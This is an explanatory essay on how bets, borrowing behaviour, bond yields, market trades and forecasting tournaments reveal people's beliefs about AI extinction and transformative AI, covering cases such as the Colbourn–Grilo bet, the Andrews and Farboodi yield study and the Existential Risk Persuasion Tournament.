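A prepaid bet is most useful to someone who will spend the money, has no savings and can't borrow elsewhere, but that is also the person a doubter should trust least to repay. Readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post had noticed that someone certain of an apocalypse wouldn't plan to own anything the day after it. If the world survived, she might declare bankruptcy and leave the doubter unpaid.

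The risk of default affects what the bet shows about both parties. If there is only a 60% chance that the believer will repay when humanity survives, the doubter in the 2024 bet just breaks even at 5% interest. The probability of extinction above which the believer gains from the bet also falls, from 40% to almost zero, because she expects to repay less. If a selfish bettor thinks she might default, an observer therefore can't infer anything about her credence from her accepting the bet.

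Grilo expected to receive 90% of the possible benefit, based on what he knew about Colbourn and what Colbourn had told him. He considered the possibility that Colbourn would keep the money to fight AI risk, but thought the world of 2027 would look about as dangerous as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would have no new reason to break his word. One commenter argued more generally that it would be irrational for someone who thinks the world is almost certainly doomed, and that money might help save it, to set any aside for repayment. Colbourn rejected this even for someone more than 90% sure of doom. He said that people who damage what everyone shares for short-term gain had caused the problem.

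Colbourn wanted to make larger bets, up to $250,000, and looked for ways to guarantee payment. He preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said he valued at more than the stakes. He also considered these forms of security:

- A contract with his house as collateral, although he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce it.
- A third party who holds the repayment money until the deadline, which would stop him from using it.
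- An automatic cryptocurrency contract, which would need far more collateral than the debt in case the market fell.

Most collateral that protects the doubter ties up money the believer wanted to use. A house is the exception, because the believer can keep living in it or renting it out while it backs the debt. But a bet secured by a house looks much like a mortgage, so it might have to comply with laws on mortgages and excessive interest.

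In March 2025 Colbourn and a donor called bruce tried a conditional gift instead of a wager. As bruce (2025) describes in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, he gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn separately promised to give him or his chosen charity $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time. They hoped the promise of a gift would be easier to enforce than a wager, though bruce warned that he was not a lawyer and had no guarantee that it would work.

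Colbourn got easier terms this time. Assuming the risk is the same every year and money earns 5%, he gains if he puts the chance of such a catastrophe by January 2028 above about 33%. The instalments also let bruce find out early whether Colbourn would pay, since the first fell due 18 months before the second.

### Would a sincere believer borrow heavily?

Caplan argues that people who took their pessimism about AI seriously would "obviously" borrow massively to enjoy their last years, because nobody would have to repay the loans after extinction. He says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be doing so.

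How much a sincere believer should borrow depends heavily on her credence. Suppose she will earn $200,000 over the next four years and, if humanity survives, another $200,000 over the four years after that. She can borrow at 20% for the whole period. If the value of a dollar to her halves when her spending doubles, her best choices are as follows.

| Credence in extinction before repayment | Best amount to borrow |
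|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing |
| 20% | About $3,700 |
| 60% | About $62,000 |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or 20% should borrow hardly any more than she otherwise would, even though odds like that would alarm most people. She will probably live on with the debt, and a dollar matters more to her when she is poor. At 60%, roughly the figure Colbourn gave in the discussion under Grilo's post, Caplan's argument is much stronger. Someone with that credence, ordinary tastes and access to credit should take on more than a year's income in debt.

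Many believers would still have reasons not to borrow. There may be little they want to buy, or they may care more about their work to prevent the catastrophe, which bankruptcy would disrupt. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that he would feel uncomfortable taking out a loan he expected never to come due, unless the lender knew he expected this. Other readers thought a borrower had no duty to tell the bank about an unusual forecast. Caplan could also be missing believers who act on their forecast in ways that nobody at a conference would notice. For example, a person who expects to die in five years can save less for retirement, which moves money to the present without a loan or interest.

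Most people who worried about nuclear war in the 1960s went on paying their mortgages. This suggests that they thought survival likely enough to plan for, but it doesn't show that they were insincere or that the danger was imaginary. Similarly, the ordinary finances of people who fear AI are some evidence that they aren't nearly certain of imminent extinction, but very little evidence against their believing it has a 10% or 20% chance of happening.

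### Betting to be believed

Neither Yudkowsky nor Colbourn gave the extra spending money as his main reason for betting. In a comment under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one of them on the match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky had the half-joking idea of using Caplan's luck and his own bad luck to save the world. The terms required Caplan to mention this in the announcement. Yudkowsky added that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about what would happen.

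Other commenters gave reasons not to infer much from $100. Ted Sanders, who also has a bet with Barnett on economic growth, thought the most important question was whether anyone would remember to settle this one in 2030. Another mocked the stakes as trivial compared with the bettors' incomes.

Colbourn chose a sum as large as €20,000 because he thought another small bet would attract little attention. In the discussion under Grilo's post, he said a major motive was to signal how serious he was and to challenge people who were sure that AI posed no near-term threat to back their opinion with money. He had hoped to bet against an opponent of AI safety, not someone from his own community. He also said that a given sum for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than double that sum in 2028.

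Some commenters thought these motives made the bet poor evidence of what Colbourn believed. One found it slightly bad to present a bet as a judgment about the facts when the bettor expects to lose money and hopes to make up for it in publicity. Another agreed that this sort of signalling makes it harder to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose. He thought there was a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, and otherwise expected his investments to more than cover the debt.

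Colbourn's numbers are consistent with the bet. At a 50% probability of extinction and 5% interest, the repayment costs him about €8,400 on average in today's money, leaving him an expected gain of about €1,600. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, which puts his probability of extinction by that month slightly below 50% but still above the 40% threshold.

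But the bet adds little support for the 50%. If the publicity was worth €6,700 to Colbourn, his threshold falls to zero. The value he placed on early money for PauseAI would also be enough to bring it to zero, because he would have considered €10,000 in 2024 a good deal even if he had been certain of having to pay back €20,000 in 2028. So, given his stated reasons for betting, he could have made the same decision if he had put the probability of extinction by the end of 2027 at 5%.

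A public bet is still somewhat cheaper for a person who means what he says. A bettor who secretly put extinction at 5% would expect to lose about €5,900 on Grilo's terms, about €7,500 worse than the result Colbourn claimed to expect. That is a modest price for a campaigner who wants attention. The bet is therefore good evidence that Colbourn cares about AI risk and PauseAI, since someone who didn't care would have had no reason to make it, but his stated figures are a better guide to his credence. His campaigning motive gave Grilo some reassurance, because Grilo thought a man betting for a cause was more likely to pay.

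### An experiment without publicity or repayment

Economists have measured belief in an approaching end of the world in a way that avoids most of these difficulties. The American radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that the Rapture, in which God would take the saved to heaven, would come on 21 May 2011. Those left behind would suffer until God destroyed the Earth in October. In the weeks before the May date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered 23 of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted Rapture.

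Each participant marked the amounts, up to $500, that they would rather receive in four weeks than take $5 that day. One or more coin tosses decided whether the choice would count, and the researchers then drew an amount at random. If the participant had marked that amount, they received a cheque for it dated four weeks later. Otherwise, they received a cheque for $5 that day. As with a proper scoring rule, participants did best by marking their true preferences.

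Hanson's problem was separating belief from impatience. Augenblick and colleagues addressed it by making the same offer to 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who have similar beliefs but gave no special meaning to 21 May. Half of the Adventists would wait for $7 or less. All but one of Camping's followers preferred $5 immediately even to $500 after the predicted Rapture, and the exception required $200 to wait. If Camping's followers were as impatient as the typical Adventist, $500 in four weeks would be worth about $355 to them now, ignoring any doubt about the future. Preferring $5 to that implies they thought the Rapture was at least 98.6% likely.

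The choices were private, so the participants had no audience to impress, and they never had to repay anything. The result is therefore much better evidence of sincerity than a public wager. But the experiment was small, and about half the people approached declined to take part after reading the consent form, some because it seemed too much like gambling. The researchers also couldn't offer sums large enough to test whether a believer would turn down $5,000 or $500,000.

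Several participants said they were making financial decisions because they expected the Rapture, and the press reported that followers were emptying their bank accounts and closing businesses. Caplan expects sincere believers in AI doom to behave this way. But Camping's followers were almost certain of a date a few weeks away. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance by 2030 would behave very differently, and a similar experiment could detect that belief only by offering payments several years apart.

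### Betting on policies that would go with survival

Another proposal keeps the usual order of payment but changes the event. A believer could bet that governments will adopt policies that make extinction less likely, such as an American moratorium on new data centres or a serious agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. She is more likely to be alive to spend the money if she wins, and if she loses, it will be in a future where she may not need the money.

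Suppose Dana thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of passing before 2030. She thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving if it passes and a 40% chance if it doesn't, and money is useless to her if she is dead. By the general formula for money that is worth more in one outcome than in the other, a contract paying $1 if the moratorium passes is worth up to

(0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 18 cents

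to her. She can buy it from traders who have no opinion about extinction and think the moratorium has a 10% chance too. An exchange holds both stakes, which removes the risk that a doomed believer will spend the repayment.

This calculation compares the contract with a dollar that Dana would otherwise keep until 2030. But if she would otherwise spend the dollar today, she is certain to enjoy it, and the contract is worth only 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 cents. At a market price of 10 cents, she should buy it with her savings for the 2030s but not with money for this year's holiday. Unlike a prepaid bet, which gives a believer money at the start, a policy bet makes her wait for money she thinks she may not live to spend.

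People who want money to reduce the danger, rather than to spend on themselves, have to consider when donations would help most. A very good policy might solve the problem and leave little for donations to do, while donations may be useless if politicians come nowhere near passing one. Money would then do the most good after a weak policy or a narrow defeat, so a bettor would have to judge which side of the contract pays out in those cases. Money in a contract also can't pay for lobbying in the meantime, and whoever takes the other side gains a small financial interest in stopping the policy.

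Even when such a bet suits the believer, an observer learns little about extinction from it. If Dana pays 15 cents for the contract, she might think the moratorium has a 15% chance and would make no difference to survival. Or she might think it has an 8% chance and that humanity is twice as likely to survive with it as without it. If many believers bought for the second reason, the price would no longer be a good forecast of whether the moratorium will happen.

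## What interest rates imply about transformative AI

Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's apocalypse contracts would only reproduce interest rates. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) later used the same connection. If people who expect an AI boom or an AI catastrophe want to save less and borrow more, the interest rates on ordinary government bonds should already show whether investors expect either. The paper developed this argument from a post the three economists had published that January.

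The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is the return on a loan after subtracting inflation. People save so that they can spend later. They have less reason to save if they expect to be several times richer in ten years, when an extra dollar would matter less to them, or if they expect to be dead by then. Either expectation makes people less willing to lend and more eager to borrow, which pushes the real rate up until enough people are willing to lend. A low real rate would therefore suggest that investors expect neither utopia nor extinction, though a high rate wouldn't show which of the two they expect.

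### The formula

Economists call the basic relation the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey who worked out how to measure belief. With a separate term for extinction, it is

r ≈ ρ + θ·g + δ.

Here *r* is the yearly real rate, *ρ* is impatience (how much people prefer spending this year to spending next year, all else equal), *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *g* is expected growth in consumption per person. *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. It is 1 under logarithmic utility, where a dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. In that case, with 1% impatience and 2% growth, the real rate is about 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be about 31%.

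A small chance of a boom has a smaller effect. Suppose consumption has a one-in-ten chance of growing by 30% next year and otherwise grows by the usual 2%. A bond that pays one dollar in a year is then worth

(0.9/1.02 + 0.1/1.30)/1.01 = 95.0 cents

today, which is a yield of about 5.3%, compared with 3.0% if there were no chance of a boom. A one-in-ten chance of extinction would raise the yield to 14.5%. The dead have no use for the dollar at all, while a year of 30% growth takes away only about a fifth of its value.

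Uncertainty about growth pushes interest rates down. If AI could make people much poorer as well as much richer, they may save more as a precaution, because a dollar matters most when they are poor. In Chow and colleagues' formula for uncertain growth, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in growth lowers the interest rate by two percentage points when *θ* is 1.

A bond's price, like the odds of a bet, depends on both how likely each outcome is and how valuable money would be in that outcome.

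### Growth forecasts and real rates

Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the formula on past data. They took ten-year real rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and from ordinary bonds after subtracting professional forecasts of inflation. They compared these rates with ten-year growth forecasts from a dataset covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on the measure, with an average of 0.53.

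The direction was the same throughout, but changes in growth forecasts explained at most 10% of the changes in rates. To limit noise, Chow and colleagues left out cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, although including them didn't change the direction. The data support the formula for ordinary changes in growth, but an AI explosion would raise growth by about 28 percentage points, so applying the formula to transformative AI means assuming it holds for a change more than 50 times as large.

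There are no past human extinctions to study, so Chow and colleagues relied on research about how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results show that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't measure how much interest rates would rise if everyone came to expect a shorter life at the same time.

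### What current yields imply

The yield on 30-year American government bonds passed 5% in May 2026, according to The Economist's *Investors fear another surge in inflation* (2026). That yield includes compensation for expected inflation, so if investors expected 2.5% a year, the real yield was about 2.5%. This is slightly less than the 3% that the formula gives for an economy with normal growth and no risk of extinction.

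Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, argues that real interest rates would be higher if new technologies were about to cause a sustained productivity boom, even one much smaller than transformative AI would bring. He bases this on the last such boom, which began about 30 years ago, when American output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years.

In their original post, Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for low long-term rates. Either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come. Low rates are also consistent with a moderate probability of transformative AI. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 30% in 15 years and stay there, the formula would put the 30-year yield at about 16%. If they gave this a 25% chance and otherwise expected normal growth, the yield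 would rise only from 3.0% to 4.0%. A dollar would be worth almost nothing in the boom, so the bond's price would depend almost entirely on the other 75%.

An observer therefore needs to know quite precisely what the yield would be without AI. The table assumes an actual 30-year real yield of 2.5% and gives the implied chance that a dollar will be worthless by the time the bond pays, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want.

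| Real yield if nobody expected transformative AI | Implied chance that a dollar becomes worthless |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0% |
| 2.0% | 14% |
| 1.5% | 25% |
| 1.0% | 36% |

Economists can't estimate the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate once temporary shocks have passed, to within half a percentage point. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) compare several estimates in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?", and the four they derive from bond prices differ by about a percentage point. Long-term yields are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth soon, but they can't be used to tell a 5% chance from a 25% chance.

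### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in yields avoid some of this difficulty, because most other influences on them change slowly. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bond yields around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

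Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. The formula predicts that yields will rise if investors take a new model as a sign of faster growth or greater danger. Instead they fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

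Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that a change as large as the one in the 15 days on either side of a release would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For the longer window, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out luck. A second test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, gave weaker results.

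They also used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases that moved the date closer. This makes coincidence less likely and suggests that bond investors were reacting to AI, although not in the way the formula predicts.

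#### What the fall could mean

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) presented an earlier version of the study and answered the title question "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously. Both conclusions are based on falling yields. A move in yields in either direction suggests that investors think AI matters to the whole economy, but inferring what they expect from it requires knowing why yields fell.

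In the simplest model, where one typical investor stands in for everyone, yields fall when investors come to expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the 30 releases together would have had to lower expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 points. Neither figure is believable. The first would wipe out most of normal growth. The second requires that investors started with a chance of at least 2.9% a year, or about 59% over 30 years, before ChatGPT had made most of them think about AI at all.

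Economists have proposed several other ways for AI news to affect yields:

| What good news about AI leads investors to expect | Effect on long-term real yields |
|---|---|
| Higher consumption for everyone | Up |
| More borrowing to build data centres and equipment | Up |
| Gains for shareholders and losses for bondholders who live on wages | Down |
| More saving by the rich, who receive most of the gains | Down |
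| Higher tax revenue, which makes government debt safer | Down |
| New goods that keep an extra dollar valuable | Little change |

The economist Caleb Maresca modeled the split between shareholders and bondholders. In his baseline case, reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The people who set bond prices in this model don't own the AI companies. They may lose their wages to AI, so they save more and accept a very low return. If Maresca is right, low yields are not evidence against transformative AI. However, in his earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives, which pushes rates up well in advance.

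In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron attribute the fall in yields to expected tax revenue. They estimate that a doubling of GDP would raise revenue by about 110%. Faster growth would make it easier for the government to repay its debt, so investors would accept a lower yield. If this explanation is right, the cost of insurance against an American default should fall when a strong model comes out. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in that cost, which counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

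The prospect of new goods also weakens the original argument. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would soon matter little to them. But if AI leads to cures for diseases that no one can treat today, people might want to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel a boom's effect on interest rates, though extinction risk would still raise them.

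Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes the result look less general. It found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The total effect of AI news may therefore be smaller than the closed releases suggest. Using three-day windows around 26 releases, Christensen and Rudebusch found that their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. This agrees with Andrews and Farboodi but adds little independent support, because the two studies cover nearly all the same releases.

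### Public debt and borrowing for AI

Most estimates of the natural rate have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. If AI had raised the 30-year yield from 1.5% to 2.5%, the probability of a worthless dollar would be 25%, according to the table of implied chances. But AI is an unlikely cause, since Christensen and Rudebusch found that rates fell when AI news arrived and that much of the rise came before ChatGPT.

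Government borrowing is the obvious alternative explanation for the rise in real rates. Christensen and Rudebusch cite a study that found long-term real rates rise by about a quarter of a percentage point when the projected deficit grows by 1% of GDP. On that estimate, deficits larger by 4% of GDP would explain the whole increase. But they found that rate changes around 52 pieces of federal budget news added up to only about 20% of it. News about monetary policy accounted for none, and they call the rise a puzzle. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* attributes the high rates of 2026 to expansionary budgets and a loss of confidence in American policy.

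Borrowing by AI companies could also raise rates without anyone expecting transformative AI. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers, even if the data centres turn out to be a waste of money. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to increase the demand for capital and has slightly raised his estimate of the natural rate. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, expects AI to hold down prices, which would allow lower rates for some time. Because central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates, outsiders should be cautious about inferring AI timelines from interest rates.

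### Whether investors have considered the question

The inference from low rates also assumes that somebody has thought about AI and traded on the conclusion. Many buyers of 30-year bonds are pension funds and insurers that need a safe payment on a set date and may never have considered what AI will do by then. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Metaculus forecasters have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95% since autumn 2023. Bond investors either disagree with those forecasters, don't expect human-level AI to make people much richer, or haven't considered the question.

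Chow and colleagues reply that ordinary savers can ignore AI completely as long as traders foresee its effects, because the traders can profit by correcting bond prices. To do so, a trader shorts long-term bonds, meaning she borrows them, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. If the real yield on a 30-year bond with a single payment rose from 2.5% to 3.5% tomorrow, its price would fall by 25%. If the yield fell to 1.5% instead, the price would rise by 34%, and she would lose more than she hoped to gain.

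She also needs other investors to change their minds while she still holds the position. If she is right that transformative AI will arrive in 2045 but nobody else notices until 2040, she could lose money for 14 years. Few fund managers have clients who would wait that long. Prices could therefore stay wrong about distant events even if some traders knew better, much as a thinly traded AGI contract can stay overpriced. This explanation is weaker for people who expect transformative AI within five years, since the evidence that would persuade other investors should then appear soon. In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

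### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen introduced the original essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). He has repeatedly asked people who predict an AI catastrophe whether they are short the market, meaning that they have made trades that would profit if prices fell. His point resembles Caplan's about borrowing, except that believers who made such trades could become rich if they were right before everyone else.

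The usual reply is that a short position pays only if prices fall while people can still trade. Suppose a believer puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 40%, but thinks investors will see it coming in only a quarter of those cases. That gives her a 10% chance of winning money she could spend. If a contract that pays $8 after a market crash costs $1, it is worth only 80 cents to her on average, so she should refuse it despite her forecast.

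Betting against shares in particular may be the wrong trade for someone who expects an AI catastrophe. She might expect AI companies to make enormous profits for several years before they lose control of their machines. In that case she should buy their shares now and sell them while there is time to spend the money. If she shorted the shares instead and they doubled in price, she would lose her whole stake before the catastrophe she predicted.

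Someone who expects a boom still can't be sure whether share prices will rise or fall. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to convert those profits into today's money. In the formula, growth of *g* adds *g* to profits and *θ·g* to the interest rate. If *θ* is 1, the two effects cancel, and if it is larger, share prices fall relative to current profits. Chow and colleagues mention a study of mortgages that implies a *θ* of 10, which would make shares fall sharply on news of faster growth. The share prices of particular companies are just as hard to predict, because a government might seize the profits or a private rival might earn them. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting reaction to model releases in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares.

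Chow and colleagues suggest a better trade for people who think markets are wrong, which is to borrow while real rates are low or bet that they will rise. They argue that it would pay off whether other investors came to expect a boom or a catastrophe, so the bettor doesn't have to know which is coming. But those investors must come to expect one or the other early enough for the bettor to use the winnings. Cowen's challenge is therefore fair to someone who predicts several years of growing public alarm, but weak against someone who expects a sudden catastrophe that almost nobody foresees.

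Profiting from a bet on rising real interest rates wouldn't prove a trader right about AI. Someone who made that bet in 2021 would have made money by 2025, but Christensen and Rudebusch's evidence suggests that AI news would have reduced the gain.

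## Forecasting tournaments that pay without waiting for the event

A trader who thinks bond investors have overlooked AI may have to wait many years for them to notice it. Forecasting tournaments can reward people much sooner. Many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers pay those who score best. If a question is about next month, the organisers can wait for the outcome and apply a proper scoring rule. They can score forecasts about 2100 without waiting, by comparing them with one another.

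### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with good records into two independent teams and pay each person by how close her forecast is to the other team's median. They prefer to recruit "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments.

The organisers can pay within weeks, before anyone knows whether AI will make money worthless. Payment also doesn't depend on anyone surviving the event, so they can ask about extinction without the loan that a prepaid bet involves.

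Suppose Farah thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. The organisers will pay her $100, minus 10 cents times the square of the difference, in percentage points, between her forecast and the other team's median.

| Farah's report | Payment if the other team's median is 20% | Payment if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100.00 | $77.50 |
| 12.5% | $94.38 | $94.38 |
| 5% | $77.50 | $100.00 |

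If Farah doesn't know what the other team's median will be, her best report is the average of the values she expects, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks 15% and 25% are equally likely, she should report 20%. She therefore does best by reporting her own credence when she expects the median to equal it on average. That expectation is reasonable if she thinks the other team's members have seen similar evidence, judge it as she does, and will report honestly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls accuracy the "Schelling point" here, meaning the answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

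If Farah expects the other team to say 5%, she should say 5% too. When everyone expects 5%, everyone says it and collects $100, the same amount they would collect if they had all said 20%. A group could settle on a number because it comes up in a quick web search or sounds respectable.

Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters also care a little about being right, which makes a shared wrong answer less stable. Suppose Farah thinks the probability is 20% but expects the others to answer 5%. If she cares about accuracy as much as about the prize, her best answer is 12.5%, halfway to her own view. If everyone privately thinks 20% and knows that the others do, each person expects the others to raise their answers too, and the only stable answer is 20%. But if Farah cares about accuracy only a tenth as much as about the prize, her best answer to an expected 5% is just 6.4%. And if the forecasters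 wrongly believe that everyone else really thinks 5%, their answers will stay too low.

It also helps if everyone knows that one forecaster always researches the question thoroughly. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. Any of the three answers could be stable, but once Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the modelling, they have to do it too in order to match her answer.

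Private information is harder to reward. If Farah has read an important article that the other team hasn't seen, she earns more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams can find an obscure article this way, but they can't find a secret, so an engineer who has seen an unreleased model would still earn more by forecasting as if she hadn't.

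### A test with questions that could be checked

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people from Prolific to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases. They randomly assigned people to three groups and promised five $100 prizes in each. One group competed on accuracy, and another on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a random draw decided the winners.

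| Group | Median error on best estimates, relative to the control average | Median error on the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Lower numbers are better, and the unit is one standard deviation of the control group's errors. For best estimates, paying people to match the panel worked as well as paying them for accuracy. It worked slightly worse for the full range of estimates, which included the values people thought the outcome had only a 5% chance of falling below or exceeding.

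The test favoured reciprocal scoring in one respect, because the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing on accuracy, so the people trying to match them had good reason to aim for the truth. In a tournament about 2100, nobody can score the panel against the outcome, and the panel and the people trying to match it may each be guessing what the other will guess.

Karger and colleagues tried the two-sided version in 2020 with two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters, who estimated how many American lives various Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right. Their combined median forecast for Covid deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September.

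In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of 15%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what others would say. The organisers could score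 these predictions about others without waiting for 2100.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but most of that gap remained. Both medians are much lower than the roughly 40% by the end of 2027 that Colbourn needed to expect a gain from his bet with Grilo.

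By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
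| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Christiano lost his bet with Yudkowsky after giving Olympiad gold an 8% chance, but even that was more than three times the superforecasters' estimate. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a probability of all four happening about 65 times higher than the superforecasters' would. But rapid progress in language models drove all four, as it did most of Barnett and Besiroglu's list, so the evidence in the experts' favor is much weaker than that factor suggests.

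The Olympiad also shows how reciprocal scoring can reward a shared mistake. Someone paid to match the superforecasters would have earned more by answering 2.3% than by answering 50%, even though 50% was far closer to the truth.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. They forecast that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

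These results don't show whose extinction forecast was better. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, and someone who predicts AI exam scores correctly can still be wrong about extinction. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

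### Markets that settle on the last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the opposing team with people who arrive later. Each participant sees all the earlier forecasts and adds one. After every forecast, the market has a fixed probability of ending, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast is used in place of the outcome. If it is 30%, a contract that would have paid $1 if AGI arrived pays 30 cents.

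In their main design, participants state probabilities instead of trading contracts. The organisers pay each person for improving on the forecast before hers, except for the last few, who receive a flat fee. If the previous forecast was *q*₀, hers is *q* and the last one is *r*, her payment is proportional to

r·ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is the logarithmic rule with the last forecast in place of the actual outcome. Suppose Farah raises the forecast from 10% to 20% and the organisers pay $100 per unit of score. She gains $12.55 if the last forecast is 30% and loses $3.67 if it is 10%. If everyone repeats the previous number to save effort, they all earn nothing, whereas reciprocal scoring would give them the full prize for agreeing.

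Farah might still try to mislead the people who come after her. Two confident forecasts that roughly agree score better than two uncertain ones that agree exactly, so she gains by exaggerating if she can pull the last forecast along with her. She has less influence when many people with evidence of their own come between her and the end. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others are honest. The proof needs these assumptions:

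- Everyone follows the laws of probability perfectly, cares only about the expected payment, and knows that the others do too.
- Everyone starts with the same probabilities, before seeing any private evidence, and knows this.
- Different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so later participants can work out what earlier ones knew.
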